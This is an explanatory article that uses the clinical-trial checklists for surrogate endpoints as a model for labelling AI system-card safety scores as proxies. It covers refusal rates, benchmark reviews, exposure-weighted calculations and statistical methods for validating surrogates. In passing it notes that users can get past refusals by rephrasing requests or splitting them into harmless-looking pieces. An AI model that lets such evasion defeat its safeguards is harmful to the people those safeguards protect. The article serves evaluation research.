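# Trial reporting rules for surrogate endpoints as a model for AI system cards

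## Surrogate endpoints, trial checklists and system cards

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in a clinical trial in place of the outcome that matters to patients. Blood pressure can stand in for stroke, and tumour growth for survival. Surrogates make trials quicker and cheaper, but some drugs that doctors prescribed because of surrogate results turned out to do harm. In 2024 an international group of trial specialists published two checklists, CONSORT-Surrogate and SPIRIT-Surrogate, asking researchers to report when a result is based on a surrogate and what evidence supports its use. AI developers have a similar reporting problem, because the system cards they publish with their models contain many test scores that stand in for harms the tests do not measure.

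### What a surrogate endpoint stands in for

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a target outcome as the outcome of direct interest to trial participants, clinicians and others with a stake in the result. Death from any cause is a common example. A surrogate endpoint replaces a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Researchers choose it because they expect it to predict the treatment's effect on the target outcome. That expectation may come from population studies, knowledge of how the disease works or earlier trials.

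One example from Manyara and colleagues is a trial of renal denervation, a procedure that uses ultrasound to disable nerves around the arteries of the kidneys. Its primary outcome, the result that determines a trial's size and main conclusion, was the change in daytime systolic blood pressure after two months. The target outcomes were stroke, coronary heart disease, heart failure and death. To infer an effect on stroke from the change in blood pressure, a reader has to rely on other research, chiefly an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, which found that larger falls in blood pressure went with larger reductions in the risk of stroke. They call for more evidence on whether a fall in blood pressure predicts the same benefit when it comes from renal denervation rather than drugs.

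Surrogate endpoints allow trials to be smaller, shorter and less expensive. Blood pressure can be measured in every participant on a given day, but only a few participants will have a stroke in any given year, so a trial that counts strokes must recruit more people, follow them for longer and spend more money. Some trials use surrogates because a rare disease may have too few patients for a trial of survival, or because very young children cannot report how they feel. Regulators also accept surrogates to speed up the approval of drugs for serious diseases that lack good treatments. Estimates of the share of trials that use a surrogate as the primary outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the field and the definition.

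### Three drugs that passed on the surrogate

The prediction can fail, and a trial may then report success for a treatment that hurts people. In the oldest of the three cases that Manyara and colleagues describe, doctors treated irregular heartbeats as a surrogate for death from heart disease. Drugs won approval because they suppressed the irregular beats, but later evidence showed that they increased mortality. Fleming and DeMets, two biostatisticians, made the case well known in a 1996 review of misleading surrogates.

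Regulators approved rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, because it lowered blood glucose, a surrogate for serious diabetic complications, cardiovascular events and death. Researchers later associated it with more hospital admissions for heart failure and more heart attacks. The link with heart failure is firmer than the link with heart attacks, which is disputed. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration eased its restrictions on the drug after a re-examination of one large trial found no higher risk of heart attack than with standard treatment.

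The third case is venetoclax, a cancer drug. The BELLINI trial tested it in patients whose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had come back or resisted earlier treatment. Patients who took the drug lived longer without their disease getting worse. Oncologists call this progression-free survival and use it as a surrogate for overall survival. But mortality was also higher among these patients. The trial would have looked like a success if the investigators had measured only the surrogate, but they had also recorded overall survival as a secondary outcome, and the higher mortality led them to end the trial early.

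Manyara and colleagues give two explanations for such reversals. A drug may cause harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, so the surrogate improves while something else gets worse. Or the drug may fail to improve the surrogate in the people for whom the surrogate tracks the target outcome. The small size and short length that make surrogate trials attractive also make them less likely to detect a rare or slow harm.

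These three cases show that a treatment can improve a plausible surrogate and still leave patients worse off. They were chosen because they ended badly, so they cannot show how often surrogates mislead. Readers can allow for the risk only if they know that a result rests on a surrogate, and trial reports have often given them little help. Of 109 reports from 2005 and 2006 with a surrogate as the primary outcome, only 37 discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

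### CONSORT and SPIRIT

Medical journals already had a tool for gaps of this kind: the reporting guideline, a checklist of what a study report must include. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers reports of finished randomised trials, studies that assign participants to treatments by chance. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two 1994 initiatives to improve trial reporting. The first version followed in 1996, with revisions in 2001, 2010 and 2025.

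SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials), which dates from 2013, does the same job for the protocol, the plan that researchers write and submit to an ethics committee before they enrol anyone. A reader who has both the protocol and the trial report can check whether the researchers reported what they had planned to measure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, which found that 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome.

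Reporting guidelines cover how a trial is described, not how it is conducted. Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *SPIRIT 2025 statement* that the protocol of a badly designed trial can satisfy every item by describing its bad design in full. There is reasonable evidence that the checklists make reporting more complete. A review of 16,604 trials found more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items in journals that endorsed CONSORT than in journals that did not. Hopewell and colleagues caution that this does not prove that endorsement caused the difference. Journals that endorse a checklist may be more careful in general.

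### How the surrogate checklists came about

CONSORT 2010 and SPIRIT 2013 had no guidance on surrogate primary outcomes. *A call for better reporting of trials using surrogate primary endpoints* announced a project to fill the gap, which began in January 2022. The project planned two extensions, which are supplements that change or add items for a particular kind of trial. *Protocol for the development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* laid out four phases: literature reviews, a survey, a consensus meeting and a campaign to get the results into use.

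In the first phase, the team searched the literature between March and May 2022, kept 90 documents and drew 17 candidate items from them. After discussion, they proposed 13 for trial reports and nine for protocols.

The second phase was a Delphi survey, which puts the same questions to a panel in successive rounds so that opinions can converge. Of 212 people who registered, 195 rated the items in the first round and 176 in the second. They came from 30 countries and included trial investigators, statisticians, clinicians, journal editors, regulators, patients and members of the public. Participants scored the importance of each item from 1 to 9. An item passed if at least 70% of raters gave it 7 or more and fewer than 15% gave it 3 or less. Participants suggested one more item, so the second round for trial reports had 14. Ten of these passed and four remained unresolved.

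The team discussed the four items at a meeting held in Glasgow and online on 13 and 14 March 2023, with 13 members of the project and 20 of the survey's participants. The 70% rule applied again. The team added two items and removed two. After some merging and rewording, the list for trial reports had 11 items, of which nine modify existing CONSORT items and two are new. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) presents the list for protocols, which has nine items, all modifications of existing ones. Eight trial investigators then tried each list on published work and found the items clear.

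This is reasonably good evidence that people who run, review and use trials regard these facts as essential. However, the project never tested whether readers who see all 11 items in a report judge the treatment differently from readers who see none.

The items for trial reports appear below in shortened form. The right-hand column gives the closest item in the 2025 revision of CONSORT.

| CONSORT-Surrogate item | What the authors must state | Closest item in CONSORT 2025 |
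|---|---|---|
| 1b.1 | In the abstract: that the primary outcome is a surrogate, and for which target outcome | 1b |
| 2.1 | The same, in the introduction | 6 or 7 |
| 6a.1 | Why the trial uses a surrogate | 14 |
| 6a.2 | Evidence, or lack of it, that the surrogate is valid, in general and in this setting | 14 |
| 7a.1 | Whether the sample size rests on a surrogate effect large enough to predict benefit | 16a |
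| 17a.1 | For a combined outcome that includes a surrogate: the effect on every component | 26 |
| 22.1 | What the findings mean, given the surrogate's known validity and the balance of benefit and risk | 29 |
| 22.2 | Whether the trial's design could capture the potential harms | 29 |
| 22.3 | Plans to verify the findings on the target outcome | 29 |
| 26.1 | Whether and how participants learned about the surrogate before they enrolled | None |
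| 26.2 | Access to the data, if the trial collected both surrogate and target outcome | 4 |

### Old numbers, new lists

The right-hand column is necessary because the main checklists changed less than a year after the surrogate extensions came out. CONSORT went from 25 items to 30 and SPIRIT from 33 to 34, with much reordering. In CONSORT, the item on outcomes moved from 6a to 14 and the item on interpretation from 22 to 29. The number 26 is easy to misread. In CONSORT-Surrogate it marks the two new items at the end of the list, on informing participants and on sharing data, but in CONSORT 2025 it marks the item on numerical results. Likewise, the SPIRIT surrogate extension attaches its item on informing participants to 26a, the old number for consent, but consent is now 32a and 26 covers data management.

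Hopewell and colleagues and Chan and colleagues withdraw the older main checklists but advise authors to keep using the existing extensions until these are aligned with the new checklists. In *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, Moher, Boutron and colleagues write that the group in charge of both checklists plans to approach the developers of each extension about this alignment. The group also wants fewer extensions, because having so many confuses authors.

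The new main checklist also does not make the surrogate items redundant. Under its guidance on outcomes, authors should explain the rationale and clinical relevance of the measures they chose. This comes close to covering surrogates, but the checklist has no separate advice on them. An author reporting a surrogate trial today therefore needs the 2025 list for the trial as a whole and the 2024 wording for the surrogate. It is safest to cite a surrogate item by its text and to give the year of the list beside any item number.

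### Two limits the authors set

Manyara and colleagues kept the extension narrow. It does not appraise the methods for validating a surrogate, which test whether an effect on the surrogate predicts an effect on the target outcome. Statisticians have proposed several such methods over four decades, and the checklist does not prescribe one or set a pass mark. Authors must report the evidence for validity, and "no evidence" is an acceptable entry.

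Second, the extension does not require anyone to change a trial's design. It strongly encourages researchers to consider every item and recommends recording the target outcome as a secondary outcome wherever possible, as the BELLINI investigators did. A team that does neither still complies if it describes openly what it did. In the companion paper, Manyara and colleagues apply the same principle to protocols.

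Because of these limits, a trial with an unvalidated surrogate, too few participants and no plan for follow-up can meet the checklist in full. The checklist was deliberately written without requirements for trial design, so it can cover every disease and every phase of research, and trial authors have less reason to hide a weakness. But readers have to notice each admitted weakness and judge for themselves what it means.

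### From model cards to system cards

AI developers have their own, much younger reporting tradition. In 2019, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed that every trained machine-learning model should come with a short document on its intended uses, the data behind it and its performance. The paper's main concern was uneven performance, such as an image classifier that works well for one group of people and badly for another. It asked developers to explain why they had chosen their performance measures, but not to provide evidence that a measure predicts harm in use.

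The system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 dealt mainly with dangerous uses and the company's efforts to prevent them. By 2026, the cards for the most capable models had grown to well over a hundred pages. Some developers call the document a model card or a model report, but this report uses "system card" for all of them.

Many of the results reported in system cards are proxy metrics, the AI counterpart of surrogate endpoints. A proxy metric can be measured accurately and still be a poor guide to the harm it stands for. A refusal rate, for example, is the share of harmful requests in a test set that a model declines to answer. It stands in for the harm people do with the model after its release, but a model with a high refusal rate may still help a determined user who rephrases a request or breaks it into innocent-looking pieces. Similarly, a score on a biology quiz may stand in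 for the help a model would give to someone trying to make a weapon, although that person would need much more than correct answers to exam questions.

Manyara and colleagues wrote their checklist items for randomised trials, and suggest that they could also be used for other studies with surrogate endpoints. System cards fall well outside that range. A developer tests its own product, often for harms that have never occurred, and publishes the results without review by a journal editor. The basic request still applies easily, since a developer can name the outcome that matters, admit that the score is a stand-in for it, and report what evidence connects the two. It is unclear whether such rules would stop readers from mistaking a proxy score for a measure of safety.

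## Naming the harm and labelling the measure as a proxy

A disclosure should first state that a result is a stand-in and name what it stands in for. CONSORT-Surrogate includes both facts in its items for the abstract (item 1b.1) and the introduction (item 2.1). Item 6a.1 covers why the researchers used a surrogate. A trial author can meet each item in a sentence or two. An AI developer needs no more space, but the sentences are harder to write because the harm that a safety score stands in for often has no agreed definition.

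### Three published examples

To illustrate item 1b.1, Manyara and colleagues quote a trial of a drug meant to prevent kidney injury from contrast dye. The investigators measured the peak change over 48 hours in NGAL, a protein in urine, and described it in the abstract as "a surrogate marker of kidney injury". A single sentence states the measure, its timing, the outcome it replaces and its status as a surrogate.

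The example for item 2.1 comes from RELEASE, a trial of the diabetes drug linagliptin. Its investigators measured how fast the pulse travels along the aorta, because it travels faster through stiff arteries. In the abstract, they presented this speed as a surrogate for arterial stiffness and early atherosclerosis (the build-up of fatty deposits in artery walls), neither of which a patient would notice. In the introduction, they also linked a faster pulse wave to a higher risk of cardiovascular events, which patients want to avoid.

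For item 6a.1, Manyara and colleagues quote SANDS, which tested lower targets for blood pressure and cholesterol in people with diabetes. Its investigators said they used surrogates because of the trial's cost, fast-changing evidence in the field, and doubts about whether a long intervention was feasible in a vulnerable population.

Manyara and colleagues had to make small changes to the wording of the first two examples. They recommend the term "surrogate endpoint" over "marker", one of many words used for the same thing. Explicit wording in the abstract also affects how databases index a trial, and so whether researchers can find it later to test how well a surrogate works.

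### Carrying the three items over to a system card

Item 1b.1 exists because some readers make decisions after reading only the abstract. The problem is larger for a system card of more than a hundred pages, because many readers will see only the executive summary, a table of results or the launch announcement. The proxy label therefore has to appear in those places, next to the score. The equivalent of item 2.1 is a second statement at the start of each risk chapter, for readers who go straight to that chapter.

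Developers often have good reasons to give under item 6a.1. Before release there is no record of harm in use, some harms are too rare to count, and it would be unethical to let an attack go ahead in order to measure it. Other reasons, such as a test's availability, are weaker. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) notes that many organisations adopting AI lack evaluation staff and rely on whatever tests are available, which rarely address the questions they care about most. A developer that picked a test because it was available should report that reason. Readers may then give its score less weight than the score from a test chosen because the harm could not be observed.

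Giving a reason does not replace evidence that the proxy predicts harm, which CONSORT-Surrogate covers in a separate item.

### Writing down an outcome that someone could observe

"Safety" and "misuse" are too broad to name a target outcome. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a framework from social science that separates a background concept, a systematised concept, a measurement instrument and the resulting measurements. For self-harm, the background concept is everything people might mean by a chatbot being safe for a user in distress. The systematised concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range. The instrument is a set of test prompts with a grading method, and the measurements are the scores. Developers who go straight from the background concept to the instrument leave readers to guess what the scores represent.

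The target outcome belongs at the second level. A usable one identifies who suffers the harm, what causes it and in which deployment, and sets a time limit so that cases can be counted. For example, a developer could replace "cyber misuse risk", which meets none of these conditions, with "organisations that lose data or service to attackers who used the model through its public interface, in the first year after release". For self-harm, the developer might write "users under 18 of the consumer chat app who injure themselves after the model encouraged them or gave them instructions, in the first year after release".

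One way to check whether a named harm is observable is to ask whether an investigator with access to chat logs, hospital records and police files could count cases, even slowly and with gaps. The check also works for harms that have never happened. No one has so far engineered a pandemic with a model's help, but investigators would know what to look for.

Naming a long list of targets for one measure is little better than naming a vague target. Manyara and colleagues give the example of a childhood obesity trial in which body mass index stands in for diabetes, liver disease, asthma, heart disease, cancer, lower quality of life, behaviour problems and psychosocial dysfunction. It is unlikely to predict all eight equally well. A single refusal rate averaged over dozens of kinds of harmful request has the same weakness, and separate scores with one target each would be easier to check.

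The score needs an equally exact description. The same illustration breaks an outcome into five elements. For the renal denervation trial, they are blood pressure, the daytime systolic reading, the change from baseline, the mean, and two months. For a refusal rate, they would be the type of request, the prompt set and grader, what counts as a refusal, how the developer averaged the results, and the model version with the test date.

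### Telling a direct measure from a proxy

In medicine, the test is whether a measure reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives. That test does not transfer well to AI, because the person harmed may never have used the model. A more practical test is to look at one of the items the developer counted. The measure is direct if each item is itself a case of the target outcome, and a proxy if something else must happen before anyone is harmed. Those further events make up the gap between the measure and the harm.

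The table applies this test to four measures, with harm to people as the target. A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

| Measure | One unit | Status | What must still happen before anyone suffers harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful prompts | A reply to a test prompt | Proxy | A real user asks, gets a usable answer, acts on it and succeeds |
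| Biology quiz score | A correct answer | Proxy | Someone who wants a weapon lacks this knowledge, gets it from the model, turns it into laboratory work and carries out an attack |
| Success in a human uplift trial | A participant who completes the task | Proxy, with a smaller gap | Someone with harmful intent gets the same help, completes the remaining steps and carries out an attack |
| Rate of confirmed incidents in use | A confirmed case of harm | Direct, if "incident" means harm | Nothing |

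Whether a measure is a proxy depends on the claim it is used to support. A refusal rate directly measures how a model treats a particular list of prompts, but it becomes a proxy when a developer presents it as evidence about misuse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise defines a proxy as a score or signal used to support an inference about a broader target. It adds that a high proxy score alone cannot show that the target is getting worse. Detecting that requires measuring the target independently.

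The uplift trial is the hardest of the four to classify. It involves real people doing a task, so readers may mistake it for the outcome itself. Medicine has a similar middle category, the intermediate endpoint. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for surrogates, illustrates it with exercise tolerance. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* gives the example of fruit and vegetable consumption as a stand-in for cardiovascular events. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* reports complaints that the term "intermediate outcome" is vague. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a patient who can walk further is already better off, whereas nobody has suffered harm when a volunteer finishes a laboratory exercise.

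An uplift trial can also fail to measure its more modest target, human ability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of outcomes that cover only the part of a task that AI makes easier, and of scores that rise because AI makes an answer longer or more fluent. If graders mark written plans rather than finished experiments, the trial report should also disclose that gap.

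An incident rate measures harm directly only if it counts confirmed harms. A count of usage-policy breaches measures bad requests or bad replies, and a count of user complaints partly measures how easy it is to complain. Even a count of confirmed harms will miss cases, and a company that investigates more thoroughly will find more of them. This undercount is a different problem from the gap between a proxy and actual harm. Better investigation can reduce the undercount, but more testing of the same prompts cannot show whether harm followed.

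### What 210 safety benchmarks disclose

A review that first appeared in January 2026 shows that AI safety benchmarks, the fixed tests developers use to compare models, fall far short of this kind of disclosure. Of the 210 benchmarks reviewed, 81% test only risks that researchers have already documented, and 79% reduce safety to pass or fail, so a slightly unhelpful reply and a dangerous one can count the same. Only 38% ground their definitions or proxies in an established framework, such as a regulation or a social standard, and 34% state which risks they leave out.

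One reviewer coded the benchmarks and a second checked the results, so the team asks readers to treat the counts as approximate. The review covers benchmarks rather than system cards. A careful developer could add what a benchmark's creators omitted, but one who copies only the score into a card repeats the omissions.

The reviewers describe many safety scores as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Benchmark designers first replace a broad idea such as safety with a set of scenarios or prompts, then replace the model's behaviour in those scenarios with a number, often one that another AI model assigns. The first step can leave out harms that develop over a long conversation, since 68% of the benchmarks reduce use of a model to a single question and answer. The second can combine very different kinds of request into one total. The reviewers cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" split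 into separate groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play. If a model's refusal rate for that label rises from 80% to 90%, the number does not show which of these groups the model now refuses more often.

A label therefore has to describe two gaps. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) usefully separates assumptions about the task from assumptions about the outcome. A task assumption might be that real users phrase requests as the test does, and developers can make that more likely to hold by writing more realistic prompts. An outcome assumption might be that people who receive a harmful answer go on to cause harm. Checking that requires data from outside the test, which better prompts can't provide.

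### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

The reviewers offer a way to close part of the first gap. Benchmarks usually report how often a model fails on each kind of request but not how often people make such requests. The reviewers combine the two:

expected exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

The refusal rates come from AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark whose risk categories are based on government regulations and company policies. The shares come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million conversations with a free public chatbot. *WildChat* used OpenAI's moderation software to classify the content. The table shows the calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in March 2024.

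| Category | Refusal rate | Failure rate | Share of queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |

These products match the reviewers' printed results, allowing for rounding. The refusal rates for sexual content and violence differ by only about four percentage points, but sexual content has 9.6 times as many expected failures. Most of that difference is due to sexual content being 7.5 times as common in WildChat, as its failure rate is only 1.3 times as high. The example is useful for its method rather than as evidence about current models, since Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* page now lists the benchmark as saturated.

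The result depends heavily on which conversations the shares come from. The WildChat paper warns that its users came largely from the IT community and from links on Reddit, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid elsewhere. It also reports that sexual content makes up 0.08% and violence 0.06% of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users chose to post. With those shares, the expected failures per 100,000 queries fall to 16 for sexual content and 9 for violence. In Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote as training data, the shares are 0.02% and 0.06%, which reverses the order, giving 4 expected failures for sexual content and 9 for violence.

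None of the three collections is a representative sample of ordinary use. The reviewers acknowledge the bias in WildChat and claim only that even rough shares can change how a benchmark result looks. The recalculation supports that claim, but not the general conclusion that users encounter ten times as much harmful sexual content as violent content. A developer could get much better estimates from its own logs than from any public dataset.

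The formula rests on two further assumptions. The first is that the failure rate on test prompts equals the rate on real requests, although a language model wrote most of the AIR-Bench prompts, with human review. The second is that every reply that is not a clear refusal, including an ambiguous one, is a failure. Even with perfect data, the formula would give the frequency of exposure, not harm. Some of the sexual material in WildChat is fiction that users requested, and much of it may not belong in the count if the target outcome is abuse of real people.

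In a second example, the reviewers estimate in dollars what copyright failures might cost a platform with 3.65 million queries a year. They multiply five numbers: a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo, a 1% share of relevant requests, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment, the number of queries, and a typical award of $31,591. The result is about $13,800, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. Two of the inputs are themselves proxies. The 1% is the share of requests that try to trick a chatbot out of its safeguards, on any subject, and the 0.2% is the ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices. The typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the few very large awards that would dominate an ordinary average. The reviewers present the estimate as an illustration. It covers the platform's costs, which may be a poor guide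 to what copyright holders lose.

### If every measure is a proxy

A reader could accept all this and still doubt that the label is worth printing. *The Benchmark Trap* contrasts benchmarks, which measure abstract ideas only indirectly, with rulers and scales. On that view, every safety score is a proxy. Incident counts rely on reports and investigations, and even a trial that counts deaths from heart disease relies on someone to record the cause correctly. If a developer has to put the same warning beside every number, readers will learn to skip it.

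This is a sound objection to using the word "proxy" alone. In the review of 210 benchmarks, 94% acknowledge some uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer, but only 34% state which risks they leave out. This suggests that warnings general enough to apply to any test are easy to write and often come without specifics.

But item 1b.1 asks for more than the word. Its second half requires the name of the target outcome, which differs from one score to the next, and for AI a developer should add the gap between them. For the Claude 3 Haiku result on violence, a label might read:

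> The model refused 84.8% of the violence and extremism prompts in AIR-Bench 2024. This refusal rate is a proxy metric for deaths and injuries in attacks that people plan with the model's help through the public app in the year after release. The prompts are single requests, so the score leaves out users who spread a request over several messages. It also does not show whether people who get an answer can act on it. The developer used this test because such attacks are too rare to count before release.

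A critic can dispute almost every sentence of this, for example by arguing that the target should include threats and harassment, or that the developer could have tested longer conversations. The wording would have to change for a quiz score or an uplift trial, because the missing steps are different.

The reviewers do something similar in their own test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts that result in injury, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because the reviewers assumed it had a 59% share of use and the Anthropic model 3%. They specify the group, the country and the kind of crisis, and add that their figure does not estimate how many teenagers came to harm.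 A reader who saw only "12.5%, proxy metric" for each model would have no reason to suspect that the estimated burden differed.

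## Measuring whether a proxy predicts the outcome

A developer can name the target outcome and fully describe the gap without knowing whether the score predicts harm. Item 6a.2 of CONSORT-Surrogate addresses this problem for trials. Under this item, trial authors should report (a) the evidence that their surrogate is valid, or state that there is none, and (b) whether that evidence comes from a similar setting. Together, these make up the surrogate's validation status.

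Statisticians consider a surrogate valid only if a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the target outcome. Finding that people with better surrogate values also have better outcomes is not enough to establish this.

### Parathyroid hormone and blood pressure

Manyara and colleagues illustrate item 6a.2 with two statements of very different strength. One comes from trials whose primary endpoint was a fall of at least 30% in parathyroid hormone, which regulates calcium in the blood. The investigators agreed on this endpoint with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but acknowledged that no published data showed a clinical benefit from a fall of that size. They relied instead on observational studies, in which patients with more than 600 picograms of the hormone per millilitre of blood had higher rates of death, cardiovascular events and fracture than patients with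 150 to 300.

Such studies compare different patients, so they cannot show what happens when a drug lowers the hormone. Sicker patients may have more of the hormone and die sooner because of the same underlying disease, in which case lowering the hormone would not help them. Manyara and colleagues judge that this evidence is not enough for validation. The statement still satisfies the item because it discloses the weakness.

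The other statement concerns systolic blood pressure in the renal denervation trial. Manyara and colleagues wrote it themselves, using the analysis of 123 drug trials that linked larger falls in blood pressure to larger reductions in the risk of stroke, heart failure, major cardiovascular events and death. The analysis compared treatment effects across trials, each of which assigned participants at random, so differences in how sick participants were at the start cannot easily explain its results. They also noted that the benefits differed between classes of drug, and that renal denervation still lacks such evidence.

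Agencies that decide which treatments a health system pays for often rank the evidence for a surrogate on three levels, described in *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*. Level 3, the weakest, is a plausible biological mechanism. Level 2 is an association between the surrogate and the target outcome in individuals, which was the only level of evidence available for parathyroid hormone. Level 1, which has been shown for blood pressure, is an association across randomised trials between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the target outcome.

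### How a good predictor can mislead

A hypothetical example shows why level 2 is not enough. Suppose a trial gives 100 cancer patients the standard treatment and 100 a new drug. The surrogate is response (tumour shrinkage), and the target outcome is five-year survival.

| Group | Responders | Responders alive | Non-responders | Non-responders alive | Total alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 40 | 36 (90%) | 60 | 30 (50%) | 66 |
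| New drug | 60 | 46 (77%) | 40 | 20 (50%) | 66 |
| Both | 100 | 82 (82%) | 100 | 50 (50%) | 132 |

Tumour response predicts survival well across the whole trial, with 82% of responders alive after five years, against 50% of the other patients. The new drug raises the response rate by 20 percentage points but produces no extra survivors. An analyst might have expected eight more per 100 patients, because responders on standard treatment are 40 points more likely to survive than non-responders. But the drug shrank the tumours of the 20 extra responders without changing how long they lived, and ten of them survived, the same number as would have survived without it.

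In this example the patients' underlying health drives both response and survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes this mechanism and two others. A drug may affect survival directly, for instance through a lethal side effect. Doctors may also give more aggressive treatment to patients who do not respond. If that treatment works, patients on a drug with a lower response rate can survive as long as those on a rival drug.

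Some patients with breast cancer take drugs before surgery. They have a "pathological complete response" if the tissue the surgeon removes contains no cancer. In a pooled analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had a hazard ratio of 0.44 for recurrence, progression or death, meaning that their rate of these events at any given time was 56% lower than other patients'. Yet across trials, the drugs' effects on complete response explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on these events, with a confidence interval from 0 to 25%.

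Critics objected that the analysis included only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments in a mix of cancer subtypes. Some argued that the association across patients was sufficient by itself. Buyse and colleagues reject that argument, whatever the faults of the analysis, because an association across patients helps a doctor judge a patient's prospects but does not show which of two drugs will keep more patients alive.

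A surrogate can also pass both tests. In eight trials of 21,480 patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer, the surrogate, survival without recurrence, correlated strongly with overall survival across patients. With one outlying trial excluded, treatment effects on the surrogate explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. The surrogate also gives results years sooner, since it took about six years for 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and 13 years for 20% to die.

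An AI model can predict an outcome accurately and still miss a treatment's effect on it. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If a drug changes the risk of heart failure in a way that doesn't show up in the recording, the model's predictions will miss that effect, however accurate they were in untreated patients.

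### Testing a surrogate within one trial

Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, proposed the first formal criteria in 1989. Prentice wanted a surrogate for which a test of "no treatment effect" would also be a valid test of "no treatment effect" on the target outcome. *Informed decision‐making* gives the criteria for outcomes that occur over time. For an outcome recorded once, the two main conditions simplify to:

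P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

P(outcome | surrogate) ≠ P(outcome)

The equation means that, once a patient's surrogate value is known, knowing their treatment adds no information about the outcome. The inequality means that the surrogate must be informative about the outcome. Prentice also required that any treatment effect on the surrogate change the average risk of the target outcome.

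The invented trial satisfies the inequality but not the equation. Among responders, 90% survive on standard treatment and 77% on the new drug, so survival still depends on the treatment once the response is known. Real trials seldom give such a clear answer. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (Sofeu and Rondeau, 2020) notes that a single trial usually has too little statistical power to verify the equation. An investigator who finds no remaining difference between the groups may have too few patients to detect one.

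In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification, which starts from what would happen to the same patient under each treatment. Write S(0) and S(1) for the patient's surrogate value under the old and the new treatment, and T(0) and T(1) for the target outcome. The method sorts patients into groups, or strata, by their pair of surrogate values. It then sets two requirements. "Causal necessity" means that the treatment can change the outcome only if it changes the surrogate:

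if S(0) = S(1), then T(0) and T(1) have the same distribution

"Statistical generalisability" means that the surrogate must predict the outcome well in a future study that records only the surrogate.

In the invented trial, the new drug does not change the outcome for patients whose tumour response would be the same with or without it, so causal necessity holds. Generalisability fails because the higher response rate led to a false prediction. If the drug also had a lethal side effect in patients whose tumours it did not shrink, causal necessity would fail too.

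Nobody could do this check on real patients, because each patient receives only one of the treatments and the surrogate's value under the other stays unknown. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) points out that even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal how effects on the surrogate and on the outcome are related in individual patients. Trials do reveal average effects, which the most widely used method relies on.

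### Comparing effects across trials

The meta-analytic approach needs many randomised trials that recorded both the surrogate and the target outcome. In its simpler form it has two stages. The analyst first estimates two treatment effects in each trial i, where treatment is 1 for the new treatment and 0 for the comparison:

surrogate = aᵢ + αᵢ × treatment + error

outcome = bᵢ + βᵢ × treatment + error

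Here αᵢ is the effect on the surrogate and βᵢ the effect on the target outcome. The analyst then treats each trial as one point on a graph and fits a line through the points:

βᵢ = λ₀ + λ₁ × αᵢ + error

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes a version that gives larger trials more weight and adds the average surrogate value in each trial's comparison group as a second predictor.

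Each stage gives its own measure of the surrogate's validity. The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between the two errors in the first stage, and it measures how closely the surrogate and outcome are related in patients who had the same treatment in the same trial. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the fitted line explains. A trial-level R² of 1 would allow perfect prediction of a treatment's effect on the outcome, while a value of 0 would make the surrogate useless for predicting it. The breast cancer figures of 3% and 85% are trial-level R² values of 0.03 and 0.85.

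A high R² means that the points lie close to a line, but that line may still have the wrong intercept. *Using Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Methods to Incorporate Real-World Evidence* sets out three conditions that the statisticians Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes proposed in 1997 for a perfect surrogate. The slope λ₁ must differ from zero, there must be no scatter around the line, and the intercept λ₀ must be zero. If λ₀ is negative, a treatment with no effect on the surrogate does harm, and one that improves the surrogate slightly may do harm too.

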